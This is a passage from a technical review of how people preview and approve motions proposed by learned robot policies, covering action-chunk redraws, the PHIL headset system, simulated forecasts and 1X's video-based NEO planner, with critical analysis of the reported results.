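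Huang and colleagues tested failure detectors on several policies, including π0, π0.5 and GR00T, using only the first quarter of each run. They report the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, which would be 50% for guessing. This chance was 62% to 78% for a detector based only on disagreement between single chunks and 70% to 83% for ActProbe, although another detector beat ActProbe on some tasks. Early disagreement therefore helps predict failure, but not well enough for an approver to rely on it alone.

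*ChunkTrust* (2026) similarly found that speeds were less even across the joins between chunks in failed runs than in successful ones. Mistakes during a run may also cause the uneven speeds, since a robot that has just fumbled a grasp may need to change its plan.

### Tying the run to the preview

The most direct remedy is to store the chunk that the approver saw and execute exactly that. This removes the redraw, but only for the length of the chunk. Rosen and colleagues' headset users needed about 12 seconds per motion. At that rate, approving an eight-second trip in four two-second chunks would take 48 seconds. Re-querying the policy every 0.8 seconds would raise that to two minutes.

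The scene can change during those waits. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) also warns that pauses between chunks change how the robot moves, so the policy faces conditions it did not meet in training. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *ISS Policy* that even the same command may move the gripper freely or, if the gripper is pressing against an obstacle, barely move it.

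Some software also alters chunks before the robot executes them. *ChunkFlow* (2026) smooths the transition between chunks by mixing the old one with the new one where they overlap, gradually shifting the weight to the new one. If the old chunk passes 10 cm to the right of a glass and the new one 10 cm to the left, an equal mix goes through the glass. ChunkFlow's training encourages successive chunks to agree, which should make this rare. Still, the approver would have seen the old chunk, while the robot would follow the mixture.

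Another option is to fix the starting noise. With a flow-matching policy, the preview and the first chunk of the run are then identical if the observation is the same. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) proposes searching for a single noise vector that improves a policy's performance and using it in place of random draws. *FlowDAgger* (2026) trains a small network on human corrections to pick the noise for each situation deterministically. The scores that Pan and colleagues measured with zero noise suggest that fixing the noise need not reduce performance much.

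Fixing the noise does not fix the observations, and near a point where the robot could take either of two routes, a shadow may be enough to change which one it takes. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reran a published policy in simulation with its official random seeds. On three tasks, the scores differed from the published ones by more than 27%, and small changes in lighting, shadows or the appearance of objects may have contributed. With fixed noise, an approver who refuses a motion will also get the same one again unless the software changes the noise or the scene changes.

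Engineers can instead make each chunk continue the previous one. According to *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026), real-time chunking gives the policy the actions the robot is already committed to and generates the next chunk to fit them. *Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) keeps the starting noise of successive chunks related. The folding system pulls each new chunk towards the end of the old one during the early, noisy steps, then lets it adjust freely, an effect its designers call "mode stickiness".

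If such a method cut the chance of a switch from 2% to 0.5% per re-query, 90% of runs with 20 re-queries would keep their original mode, up from 67%. However, a policy that switches less often may also follow a bad route for longer. *IntentVLA* (2026) instead gives the policy recent images as well as the current one, which made successive chunks more consistent on all 12 of its ambiguous test tasks.

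Executing more of each chunk gives the policy fewer chances to switch modes. If the headset-controlled arm executed 20 of its 25 actions instead of 10, it would re-query half as often. With the same 2% risk of switching at each query, the chance of keeping the mode over 17 seconds would rise from 67% to about 82%. But the arm would move for 1.6 seconds without using a new image. At a quarter of a metre per second, it would travel 40 cm before it could react to a hand on the table.

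Showing the approver several sampled motions makes the uncertainty visible. *REALM* (2025) draws 50 possible motions at each decision to estimate how uncertain a diffusion policy is. Graphics processors can compute such batches in parallel, so the approver's review takes the most time. Judging 59 previews at 12 seconds each would take almost 12 minutes. Software could group similar motions and show one from each group, but a grouping error could hide the motion the approver most needs to see. Shading the whole region that the motions cover is quicker to read, but if the motions pass the glass on both sides, the shading may cover the glass as well.

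If the approver accepts every route shown, it doesn't matter which one the policy samples next. If only the right-hand route is acceptable, software must check each new chunk against it and stop the arm if the chunk goes left, much as keep-in zones confine the Mars rover. With a 2% chance of switching routes at each of 20 re-queries, about one run in three would stop at least once to wait for a new decision.

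## Showing a learned policy's next second and a half in a headset

If an approver has to accept every chunk, the robot spends most of its time waiting. PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), a system from Jiang and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, avoids this by drawing each new chunk in a headset while the arm is already carrying it out. The operator approves the chunk by doing nothing, or takes control by hand if the drawing looks wrong.

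PHIL also records which motions the operator refused and what the operator did instead. Jiang and colleagues use these records to retrain the policy, so refusing a motion can change how the robot moves later.

### What the operator sees and does

The operator wears a Meta Quest 3 headset and holds its motion controller. A QR code gives the headset and the robot a common set of coordinates. Each action in a chunk specifies where the gripper should be, which way it should point, and whether it should be open or closed. For each action, the headset draws one dot per fingertip. The dots form a blue path and a red path, which get darker towards the later actions and come together when the gripper is due to close.

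The headset also shows a virtual copy of the arm, but it only shows the arm's current position. The operator can see where the fingertips will go but has to guess how the elbow will move.

To take over, the operator holds down a trigger and moves the controller, and the gripper copies the movement, starting from its current position. Meanwhile, the policy keeps producing new chunks and the headset keeps drawing them. When a drawing looks right again, the operator releases the trigger and the policy regains control at once. That drawing can be up to half a second old, and the operator has moved the arm since, so the gripper may have to shift to rejoin the drawn path.

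### How much warning the drawing gives

A chunk contains 30 actions and the arm performs 20 actions a second, so each drawing covers 1.5 seconds. The policy outputs a new chunk every 10 actions, replacing the rest of the old one, so the arm performs only the first 0.5 seconds of each drawing. On an eight-second trip to the cup, the operator would see 16 drawings and have half a second for each, whereas Rosen and colleagues' headset users needed 12 seconds.

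Action number $k$ starts $(k-1)/20$ seconds after the chunk arrives. If an error first appears at that point in the drawing, the operator's warning time is

$$w(k) = \frac{k-1}{20} - d$$

where $d$ is the time the software needs to compute and draw the chunk. Jiang and colleagues don't report $d$, so the table assumes that it is zero, which is the best case. The distances assume that the gripper moves at a quarter of a metre per second.

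| Action where the error first appears | Warning | Distance to the error | New chunks before the arm gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 0 cm | 0 |
| 6 | 0.25 s | 6 cm | 0 |
| 11 | 0.50 s | 13 cm | 1 |
| 16 | 0.75 s | 19 cm | 1 |
| 21 | 1.00 s | 25 cm | 2 |
| 26 | 1.25 s | 31 cm | 2 |
| 30 | 1.45 s | 36 cm | 2 |

If each chunk continues the last and the policy is heading for the glass, the collision first appears near the end of a drawing. The operator gets between 1 and 1.45 seconds of warning and sees the collision again in the next two drawings. But if the gripper is 5 cm from the glass when a new chunk switches to a route that hits it, the operator gets only 0.2 seconds of warning, which is too short for anyone to react.

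An error in the last two thirds of a drawing may also disappear when the next chunk replaces it. An operator who waits to see whether it does loses half a second of warning, but one who takes over immediately will sometimes correct a motion the robot would not have made.

In *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), an operator took about 2 seconds on average to step in after a robot started to make a mistake. If PHIL's operators also took 2 seconds to step in after an error first appeared in a drawing, they would be at least 0.55 seconds late. The gripper would travel about 14 cm into the mistake, compared with 50 cm without a preview. PHIL's operators may be faster, because the operator in the 2022 study probably needed some of those 2 seconds to recognise that a real motion was a mistake. An operator who needed 0.75 seconds could prevent errors that first appear in the second half of a chunk.

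Some mistakes are easier to catch because they take longer to do any harm. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the robot has to put a carrot in a pot, and the drawing shows the gripper moving towards the pot before it has picked up the carrot. Even an operator who reacts late has time to correct this. A fingertip about to clip the rim of a glass leaves much less time, and a small error in the headset's alignment could hide the coming collision.

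### Pairing refused motions with corrections

While the operator is steering, PHIL treats each chunk the policy outputs as refused and pairs it with the 30 actions the arm performed from the same moment, so both start from the same position and last 1.5 seconds. But PHIL treats the chunk on display when the operator releases the trigger as accepted and leaves it out of the pairs.

Suppose an operator takes over just as a new chunk arrives and steers for two seconds. The policy outputs chunks at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds. The operator lets go while the last chunk is on display, which leaves three pairs. The third pair covers 1 to 2.5 seconds, so the last half second of its "correction" is the policy's own motion.

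The drawing that alarmed the operator usually isn't included in a pair, because PHIL uses only chunks that the policy outputs after the takeover begins. A takeover too short for a new chunk to arrive produces no pairs.

The labels assume that an operator who keeps steering is still refusing the motion shown in the headset, although someone busy lifting a carrot may not have noticed that the displayed motion is acceptable again. They also assume that the operator's motion was better than the policy's. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of steering robots supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. Their actions were better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, according to a reference score for each task. PHIL's operators can see the motion they are refusing, which may make their corrections more reliable, but Jiang and colleagues did not check how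 many of the labels were right.

### The training objective

Any policy trained on demonstrations already has a loss, a number that measures how badly it reproduces a given chunk. For a diffusion policy, it is the network's error in estimating the added noise. Write $\ell_\theta(A, c)$ for this loss, where $A$ is a chunk, $c$ is the situation (camera images, the robot's state and the instruction) and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. With $A^-$ for the refused chunk and $A^+$ for the correction, PHIL computes

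$$\Delta_\theta = \ell_\theta(A^-, c) - \ell_\theta(A^+, c)$$

A positive $\Delta_\theta$ means that the policy reproduces the correction better than the refused chunk. The preference loss is the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma(\beta\,\Delta_\theta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to a difference. The total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} + \lambda_{\text{pref}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$$

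Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary loss on the original demonstrations, which stops the policy from forgetting the task, and $\lambda_{\text{pref}}$ sets how much the preferences count relative to that loss.

As an invented example, let $\beta$ be 10. Before retraining, the policy reproduces its own refused chunk better (a loss of 0.1) than the operator's correction (0.3), so $\Delta_\theta$ is −0.2 and the preference loss is 2.13. If training swaps the two losses, the preference loss falls to 0.13.

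Raising the loss on the refused chunk from 0.1 to 0.5 would lower the preference loss just as much, but the policy would learn only to avoid the refused motion and would reproduce the correction no better than before. PHIL has no separate term that trains the policy to imitate the corrections.

### Results on four real tasks

Corrections can improve a policy without any preview. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025) had an operator watch a robot and take over when it seemed about to go wrong. They trained one policy on 40 full demonstrations and another on 20 full demonstrations plus 20 short corrections. In ten attempts at putting a pen in a box, using a camera on the gripper, the first policy scored 60% and the second 100%. So a fair test of PHIL has to compare it with corrections made without a headset.

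Jiang and colleagues used four tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, cooking a carrot (pot on the stove, carrot in the pot, lid on), and putting a lemon in a drawer and closing it. They tested a diffusion policy on all four tasks, and X-VLA, a larger pretrained model that takes written instructions, on all but the banana task, which X-VLA could already do almost perfectly. They trained each policy on three numbers of demonstrations per task, from 3 to 9 for the banana and from 10 to 30 for the others.

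For every combination, an operator supervised five runs with the headset and five without it. Jiang and colleagues then retrained the policies and ran each one 25 times. PHIL learned from the headset corrections. Its main rival, HG-DAgger, learned to imitate the corrections made without a headset. A third method, the residual policy, used the same corrections as HG-DAgger but learned an adjustment to add to the original policy's actions. Average success rates were:

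| | Before corrections | HG-DAgger | Residual policy | PHIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 30.0% | 44.0% | 51.0% | 70.3% |
| X-VLA | 31.6% | 57.8% | not tested | 76.9% |

With the diffusion policy, PHIL outperformed HG-DAgger by 26 points and the residual policy by 19 points. X-VLA improved the most on the lemon task. Before the corrections, it succeeded in at most 4% of runs and completed an average of 1.1 to 1.6 of the task's three stages. After five corrected runs, PHIL succeeded 92% to 100% of the time, and HG-DAgger 56% to 80%. On the carrot task, PHIL tied with HG-DAgger at two of the three demonstration counts.

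### What the preview contributed

In the main comparison, PHIL uses both a headset and a different training objective. Jiang and colleagues separated their effects using the diffusion policy and the fewest demonstrations per task. The last column averages the four tasks.

| Training objective | Corrections | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36% | 24% | 4% | 0% | 16% |
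| Imitation (HG-DAgger) | Without headset | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| Imitation (HG-DAgger) | With headset | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| Preference (PHIL) | Without headset | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| Preference (PHIL) | With headset | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
| Imitation (HG-DAgger) | Mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| Preference (PHIL) | Mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

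With plain imitation, the headset helped on two tasks, hurt on one and made no difference on the fourth. With the preference objective, corrections made with the headset gave better results on all four tasks. This may be because the preference objective depends on knowing which chunks the operator refused. Without a headset, the operator never sees those chunks, so releasing the trigger does not show that the latest one was acceptable.

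Each percentage comes from 25 runs, so a single run is worth 4 points, and chance could easily produce a 14-point difference between two entries. The averages are steadier because each covers 100 runs, so the 23-point gain from the headset under the preference objective is unlikely to come from luck in the test runs. But each entry relies on only five correction episodes, and a second set from the same operator might have given different results.

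The mixed data combined two episodes with the headset and three without. Imitation did better on this mixture than on either kind alone, and its average of 52% almost matches PHIL's best result of 54%. The preference objective fell to 12%, below the policy that had received no corrections. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the value of mixing depends on the training objective, but they do not explain the drop. Plain imitation would be safer when some corrections may have come from operators without headsets.

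The headset had a clearer effect on how the robots moved. When an operator takes over late, the correction often starts by undoing a mistake, for example by backing away from an object. Policies trained on such corrections sometimes backed away when nothing had gone wrong. Jiang and colleagues counted these needless recoveries in 120 successful runs of policies trained with HG-DAgger on each kind of correction, those made with the headset and those made without it. They found 214 without the headset and 21 with it, although corrections made up a similar share of the training data in most cases.

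This matters to approvers because an arm that suddenly retreats from a cup for no visible reason is hard to tell from one that has malfunctioned. Fewer such movements should make the robot easier to predict. But the count includes only successful runs, so it does not show how the policies moved when they failed.

Engineers can also account for late takeovers when they train a policy. *Robot Learning on the Job* treats the motion just before each takeover as a separate class, and how much motion it includes depends on the operator's reaction time. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) assumes that a person steps in only after the robot's recent errors add up to more than that person will tolerate, and uses this assumption to infer which stretches of motion the person would prefer. Both methods work without a headset, but they don't give the operator a chance to stop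 the first mistake.

### What Jiang and colleagues did not measure

The success rates show how well the retrained policies worked alone, with nobody watching a preview, so they do not measure how well people judged the drawings. Jiang and colleagues do not report how many takeovers prevented a real mistake, how many interrupted a harmless motion, or how many bad motions the operators missed.

Hit and false-alarm rates are hard to measure on a real robot because a takeover prevents the motion the operator was judging. In a simulator, an experimenter could copy the scene at the moment of takeover and let the policy continue in the copy. On a real table with soft, unbreakable objects, the robot could carry out the motion whatever the operator decided. Either method would give these rates for a learned policy, as Rosen and colleagues reported them for stored trajectories.

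Jiang and colleagues also do not report how far the arm's motion strayed from drawings that the operator had accepted. PHIL already records every chunk and every action the arm performs, so they could calculate this from existing data. For a chunk that arrives at step $t$, one measure would be

$$g_t = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=10}^{29}\left\lVert p_t^{(k)} - \tilde p_{t+k}\right\rVert$$

where $p_t^{(k)}$ is the gripper position drawn for $k$ steps ahead and $\tilde p_{t+k}$ is the position that the arm was later told to move to. The sum starts at $k = 10$ because the arm performs the first ten actions as drawn. An average gap of 5 mm would mean that operators can rely on the whole drawing. If the average were 10 cm, only the first half second would be useful.

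Such a measure would have to leave out moments when the operator was steering. Operators are most likely to take over when the policy suddenly changes route, so leaving out those moments would make the gap look smaller than it is.

### A one-second forecast in simulation

PHIL builds on *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* by Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), who tested their method in a driving simulator and on two simulated arm tasks, wiping a whiteboard and placing a metal ring over a peg.

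A row of dots on the screen shows where the car is about to go. The dots are green if the path looks safe and red if it leads to a crash, so the software does part of the operator's job of judging the path. The forecast covers ten steps, or one second. If the operator takes over with a game controller, blue dots show where their steering will lead.

Cai and colleagues' policy outputs one action at a time, so there is no chunk to draw. The software instead forecasts the motion by repeating the current action ten times. The policy chooses a new action at every step, so the forecast shows what would happen if the policy stopped reacting for a second. If an arm moves 2 cm per step and should turn after 8 cm to avoid the glass, the forecast would be a straight 20 cm line through the glass, even if the policy was about to turn. PHIL's drawings do not have this problem because they show actions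 the policy has already chosen.

The two methods also build their training pairs differently. When a person takes over, Cai and colleagues assume that their action would also have been better than the policy's at each of the next few predicted positions. They call the number of positions $L$. A larger $L$ covers more of the dangerous places the policy might reach, but the person's action becomes less suitable further along. Cai and colleagues prove that, for a small enough $\beta$ and under some further assumptions, the gap in performance between the person and the policy is of the order of

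$$\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error left after training, $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how unsuitable the borrowed corrections are, and $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how much the positions in the training pairs differ from those the policy visits. Increasing $L$ raises $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ and lowers $\delta_{\text{dist}}$. In the driving task, the best value of $L$ was 4, or 0.4 seconds. PHIL avoids borrowing corrections because it compares two whole chunks that start from the same real position.

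Five students with driving licences and gaming experience trained the driving policy. After 10,000 steps, which took 12 minutes, it completed 76% of the test drives, while the best competing method completed 46%. People controlled the car for 29% of the training steps, compared with 49% for that method.

In the arm tasks, a trained network took the person's place and decided when to intervene by applying a fixed rule to the forecast. The policy succeeded in 80% of whiteboard tests and 51% of ring tests, compared with 58% and 35% for the best competitors. These results show that the training method works when something reads the forecasts consistently, but they provide little evidence about whether people do.

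Cai and colleagues never tested their method without the forecast, so PHIL's comparison with and without the headset is better evidence about the display itself. They did test how wrong forecasts affect training. Their method still beat the competitors when they added random errors of up to 25% to the predicted positions in the driving and whiteboard tasks, but only up to 12.5% in the ring task.

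They train the policy to imitate the corrections as well as to prefer them, and they also tested these two parts of the objective separately, again with a network in place of the person. The driving policy succeeded 81% of the time with both parts, 42% with imitation alone and 4% with preferences alone. These results may be relevant to PHIL's collapse on mixed data, since PHIL imitates only the original demonstrations. Adding the corrections to PHIL's imitation part would be a simple experiment.

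### Choosing what a person reviews

An approver who gets a new drawing every half second has to pay constant attention, even if the robot rarely makes mistakes. Software could instead decide when to involve a person. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), software scores each proposed chunk against the current camera images, hands control to an operator when the scores are poor, and returns control to the policy when they recover. The operator no longer has to spot bad chunks, but the robot will carry out any bad chunk that scores well.

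In *VR-DAgger*, Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues (2026) remove the time pressure by letting a simulated robot fail first. A policy controls a robot hand with ten movable joints that must put a pan on a burner, open a drawer or turn a valve. After each failed run, the software looks for the moments when the policy was least certain. It runs the policy ten times on the same images, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measures how much the actions differ.

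The software cuts a two-second clip around each of the three least certain moments and plays the clips in a virtual reality headset. The person picks the clip that most needs correcting. The simulator goes back to that moment, and the person finishes the task using their own hand movements. The software adds each correction to the training data and retrains the policy after every 50.

As with STAC, widely varying actions do not always mean the robot is about to fail. Zurbrügg and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring only failed runs and letting the person make the final choice among the clips. An approver watching a live preview would not have the first safeguard, because the run's outcome is not yet known.

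Choosing from clips was faster than watching whole failed runs. Each correction took 12.5 seconds instead of 20.5 for the pan, 9.7 instead of 17.4 for the drawer, and 10.1 instead of 19.0 for the valve. The two methods produced policies that were about equally good. After 100 corrections, the pan policy succeeded in 72% of runs when corrected from clips and 67% when corrected from full viewing, compared with 50% for a policy trained on the same total number of ordinary demonstrations. With harder starting positions, full viewing worked better for the drawer (92% against 86%) and the valve (98% against 92%).

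Zurbrügg and colleagues tested only in simulation, where failures do no damage and the scene can be rewound two seconds. A recording also avoids the mismatch PHIL's drawings can have, because it shows exactly what the simulated robot did. But the next run starts from new noise and may fail at a different point.

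## A humanoid that generates a video of its plan and then follows it

The previews described so far show a motion that a planner, controller or policy has already produced. In January 2026, the robot maker 1X reversed that order for NEO, its humanoid home robot, with a method described in *From Video to Action* (1X, 2026). A world model generates a video of NEO doing a task, and software then works out how NEO must move to match it. 1X had earlier used a world model to estimate how often a policy would succeed, but here the world model is part of the policy.

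### From an instruction to a motion

A request goes through four steps:

1. The user types an instruction, such as "pull tissue", and NEO's camera supplies a picture of the scene.
2. The world model generates five seconds of video that starts from this picture and shows NEO carrying out the instruction. This takes 11 seconds on several graphics processors.
3. An inverse dynamics model infers the actions that would lead from one frame to the next. This takes another second.
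4. NEO performs those actions.

The world model is a diffusion model, like the policies described earlier, but it turns random noise into video frames instead of actions. 1X started with a general video generator trained on web video, then trained it further on 900 hours of first-person video of people and 70 hours of recordings from NEO.

Web videos contain no motor commands, so a separate inverse dynamics model has to supply them. 1X trained this model on 400 hours of robot data, which could include aimless movement because the model only has to predict which action turns one picture into another. It estimates the action between two frames that are eight frames apart, then moves along the video and repeats the process. It also starts from several random draws, and the software averages all the results into a smooth trajectory.

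The difference from an added preview is easiest to see in symbols. Write $o$ for the camera image, $a$ for the actions and $v$ for the video. A policy with an added preview first draws its actions and then predicts their effect:

$$a \sim \pi(o), \qquad v = W(o, a)$$

1X's system draws the video first and derives the actions from it:

$$v \sim W(o, \text{instruction}), \qquad a = g(v)$$

A mistake in an added preview video misleads the approver but doesn't change the robot's motion, whereas the robot in 1X's system tries to carry out the mistakes in its video.

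This order helps with approval because the random draw comes before the preview, as it does with MoveIt's random plans. A person who rejects the video therefore rejects the motion itself. The inverse dynamics model also uses random noise, but averaging should remove most of its effect.

1X does not describe a step in which NEO's owner approves the video, but there would be time for one. NEO needs 12 seconds of computation for five seconds of motion, so it would stand still for about 70% of a longer task. An eight-second trip to the cup would take two videos and 24 seconds of computation. When NEO finishes the motion in each video, the picture that video started from is at least 17 seconds old, and an approver's thinking time would add to that.

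### How often a good video leads to success

1X reports a success rate close to 0% when NEO carries out clearly bad videos. For example, the instruction "pull tissue" sometimes produces a video of NEO picking up the whole tissue box. If NEO did this, it would follow the video but fail the task. 1X does not say how many such attempts it made or separate wrong plans from physically impossible ones. Based on the reported rate, an approver who rejects a visibly bad video would rarely block an attempt that would have succeeded.

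It's less clear how much a good video improves the robot's chance of success. In one test, 1X generated eight videos for the tissue task and had NEO carry out the best one. NEO succeeded in 45% of attempts, compared with 30% when only one video was generated. 1X says that a person can choose the video and that a vision-language model could do this instead.

1X does not state how many attempts these two success rates are based on. It ran its main tests 30 times per task, but 45% of 30 is 13.5, so this test must have used a different number. The smallest number that gives both percentages exactly is 20, with six successes for a single video and nine for the best of eight. With 20 attempts per method, a gap of three or more successes would occur by chance about half the time even if choosing among eight videos made no difference. At the same success rates, 1X would need about 80 attempts per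 method for the difference to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

If the two rates are nevertheless close to the truth, they say something about the videos that pass inspection. Suppose that a share $q$ of videos is good, that NEO succeeds with a good video with probability $s$, and that bad videos always fail. Suppose also that the person choosing always finds a good video if there is one among the eight. Then

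$$q\,s = 0.30, \qquad s\left(1-(1-q)^8\right) = 0.45$$

The solution is $q \approx 0.67$ and $s \approx 0.45$. Two thirds of the videos would be good, but NEO would fail in 55% of its attempts to follow a good one. Generating more videos to choose from would hardly help, because the chooser almost always has a good one already.

1X's marketing promises more than its measurements support. In a press release issued the same day, 1X (2026) says that NEO can "turn any request into an AI capability on demand", but its technical account lists pouring and drawing among the tasks that remain difficult. According to smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the first owners' robots will manage only basic chores alone. For other jobs, owners can book a 1X employee to steer the robot through a virtual reality headset.

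### What the annotators judged

1X also asked people to accept or reject generated videos based on whether the motion was physically plausible, whether NEO completed the task and whether NEO's body could do what the video showed. This is close to an approver's job, except that no robot moved afterwards.

The test used three sets of 500 starting pictures, each with an instruction. The first set had difficult scenes of the kind NEO had trained on, mostly for picking up and placing objects amid clutter. The second had new tasks, such as whisking a bowl or picking the bigger of two objects. For the third, an image generator created pictures of unfamiliar household objects and rooms.

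1X used the test to compare three versions of its world model. The first was trained on the first-person human videos and detailed descriptions of each clip, the second lacked the human videos, and the third lacked both. In all three sets, annotators accepted more videos from the models trained on detailed descriptions. The human videos helped with new tasks and invented scenes, but not with familiar tasks.

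In a separate experiment, NEO attempted six tasks 30 times with each version. All three versions did about equally well at grabbing a bag of chips, the only familiar task. Only the full version ever succeeded at scrubbing a dish. 1X concludes that improving the videos also tends to improve real performance.

That conclusion comes from comparing only three versions of a model, and an approver can't use it to judge whether the robot will succeed if it follows a particular video. NEO could not have acted on the invented scenes, since they don't exist, and 1X reports no success rate for accepted videos from the other sets. 1X also did not blind the people running the robot tests to the version they were testing.

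The missing comparison would be simple to run. Annotators would judge each video before NEO followed it, NEO would follow both accepted and rejected videos, and 1X would compare the success rates of the two groups. The near-zero success rate for bad videos provides part of this comparison, but 1X does not say whether the annotators judged those videos bad.

### Why the hand stops short when the video succeeds

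1X reports that the real robot sometimes undershoots or overshoots even when the video shows the task succeeding. 1X attributes this mainly to the model's poor handling of depth. The underlying video generator learned from single-camera footage, which shows distance only indirectly.

A depth error changes a camera image very little. In a simple camera model, an object of width $w$ at distance $Z$ covers $fw/Z$ pixels, where $f$ depends on the camera. If $f$ = 500, a robot hand 10 cm wide and half a metre from the camera covers 100 pixels. Placing the hand 2 cm too far to the left moves it 20 pixels in the image, while placing it 2 cm too close to the camera leaves it in almost the same place and makes it only 4 pixels wider.

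An approver watching the video would probably notice the sideways error but miss the depth error. The video model may also fail to detect the depth error, because an image with the hand 2 cm short of the cup looks nearly the same as a correct one. NEO has two cameras in its head, according to smartmania.cz, and 1X lists depth or stereo input as a future improvement.

Extracting the actions can also add error, because the inverse dynamics model relies on a network that estimates depth from single images. Averaging many estimates reduces random errors. For example, if 16 independent estimates are each off by about 10 mm, their average is off by about 2.5 mm. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the estimates share, such as placing the cup 20 mm too close.

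1X has a measure that could reveal such errors. To choose between training stages of its world model, the company extracts actions from a generated video and compares them with the actions in a real recording using dynamic time warping. This method stretches or compresses time to find the best match between two motions, so it does not count some errors in timing. 1X does not publish the resulting distances.

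Contact is a problem even if the hand arrives in the right place. A video shows fingers closing around a cup but not how hard they press, so a grip that is too weak may look the same as a firm one. The video can also show the cup rising without anything properly holding it. 1X argues that NEO's soft, human-like body reduces the problem, because movements that work for people in videos usually work for NEO as well.

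NEO then cannot correct any of these errors, because it performs all five seconds without using a new image. Suppose its hand stops 20 mm short of the cup after two seconds. A policy that used new images during the motion could detect the gap and move closer. NEO would close its fingers on air and make the remaining three seconds of movement with an empty hand. The same would happen if somebody moved the cup. 1X says that longer tasks will require replanning during the run, and that tasks involving quick reactions or a lot of contact need faster computation.

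An approver could catch some depth errors by looking at the extracted trajectory as well as the video. The trajectory exists before NEO moves, so a headset could draw it as a ghost arm over the real table. The approver could then look from the side and see a hand stopping 20 mm short of the cup, if the headset's alignment error were smaller than that. The drawing would still not show whether the grip will hold.

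### Models that predict images and correct themselves

The 2026 tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* describes several ways to connect predicted images with robot actions. 1X's design generates a video and then infers the actions from it, while other models generate images and actions together. Some policies use only a video model's internal features, or predict future images only during training, so an approver would have no predicted video to watch.

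*Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, describes LingBot-VA, a single model with one part for images and a smaller part for actions. In each cycle, it predicts four compressed frames and then works out the 16 actions that would produce them. The robot performs the actions while its cameras record the result. The real images then replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, so the next prediction starts from the actual scene.

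A cycle takes about half a second, compared with 12 seconds for NEO's five-second motion. If the hand stops short of the cup, the next cycle can correct it. The actions also depend on the predicted frames. When Li and colleagues removed the image prediction step, the average success rate on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, fell from 93% to 48%.

LingBot-VA saves time by stopping 60% of the way from random noise to a clean frame, since its action part needs only the rough layout of the scene. Showing the frames to a person would require finishing them first, which would use up time that stopping early saves. The person would then have half a second to judge each set of frames, as in PHIL.

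Li and colleagues also tested what happens when the robot keeps moving while the model computes the next prediction. Their results on the easier version of RoboTwin were:

| How LingBot-VA predicts | All 50 tasks | Three-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Robot waits for each new prediction | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| Robot keeps moving, prediction tied to real images | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Robot keeps moving, no such correction | 74.3% | 32.9% |

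*Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why the uncorrected method's plan drifts away from reality. The model bases each new prediction on frames it imagined earlier, which may no longer match the scene. The successor model, LingBot-VA 2.0, starts each prediction from the latest real image and uses what it has learned about the effects of actions to predict what comes next while the robot moves.

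The drop from 90% to 33% on three-step tasks suggests that predicted frames go out of date quickly. It also means an approver could not rely on a long video made of several such predictions, because the correction that keeps the robot on task replaces the later part of what they saw.

### Whether the predicted frames match what follows

In *Is the Future Compatible?*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) compared predicted frames with the frames the cameras recorded after the robot acted. They tested LingBot-VA and another model, Cosmos-Policy, on simulated tasks. Predictions matched the recorded frames better in successful runs than in failed ones. Given one successful and one failed run, the match alone identified the successful one 88% of the time for LingBot-VA and 77% for Cosmos-Policy.

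Those percentages come only from tasks in which successful runs matched the model's predictions better on average. In some other tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed runs matched better. Ruan and colleagues found that in these runs the robot often stalled and the model predicted a nearly motionless scene, so the prediction was accurate.

The measure compares compressed images and has no physical unit, so it can rank runs but cannot show that the hand ended up 20 mm from its predicted position. An approver also needs the information before the robot moves, when there are no real frames to compare.

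Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2026) show in *Seeing Through the Illusion* that a model's prediction can differ from the result of the actions generated with it. In one example, the model predicted that a banana would stay near the gripper, but the real motion pushed it away. In another, a yogurt pot moved a long way in the predicted frames but barely moved when the robot acted.

Their remedy is to generate four candidates and score them before the robot moves. One part of the score checks that the commands are smooth and within the robot's limits. Another estimates how much progress the imagined frames show towards the goal. The last part uses an inverse dynamics model to infer actions from the imagined frames and compares them with the actions originally proposed. NEO's system gets its only set of actions from inverse dynamics, so it has no second set to check them against.

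With this selection, the model Cosmos 3 Edge succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts on the RoboLab benchmark, up from 3. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so this is better evidence that choosing among several predictions helps than 1X's tissue test. On the LIBERO benchmark, a different model's success rate rose from 75.1% to 78.3% over 2,000 attempts. The RoboLab model still failed about three-quarters of the time, and its average attempt took 51 minutes instead of 15.

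Ahmed and colleagues caution that agreement between frames and actions does not prove that either is correct, since both can describe the same reach towards a cup and be wrong about where the cup is.

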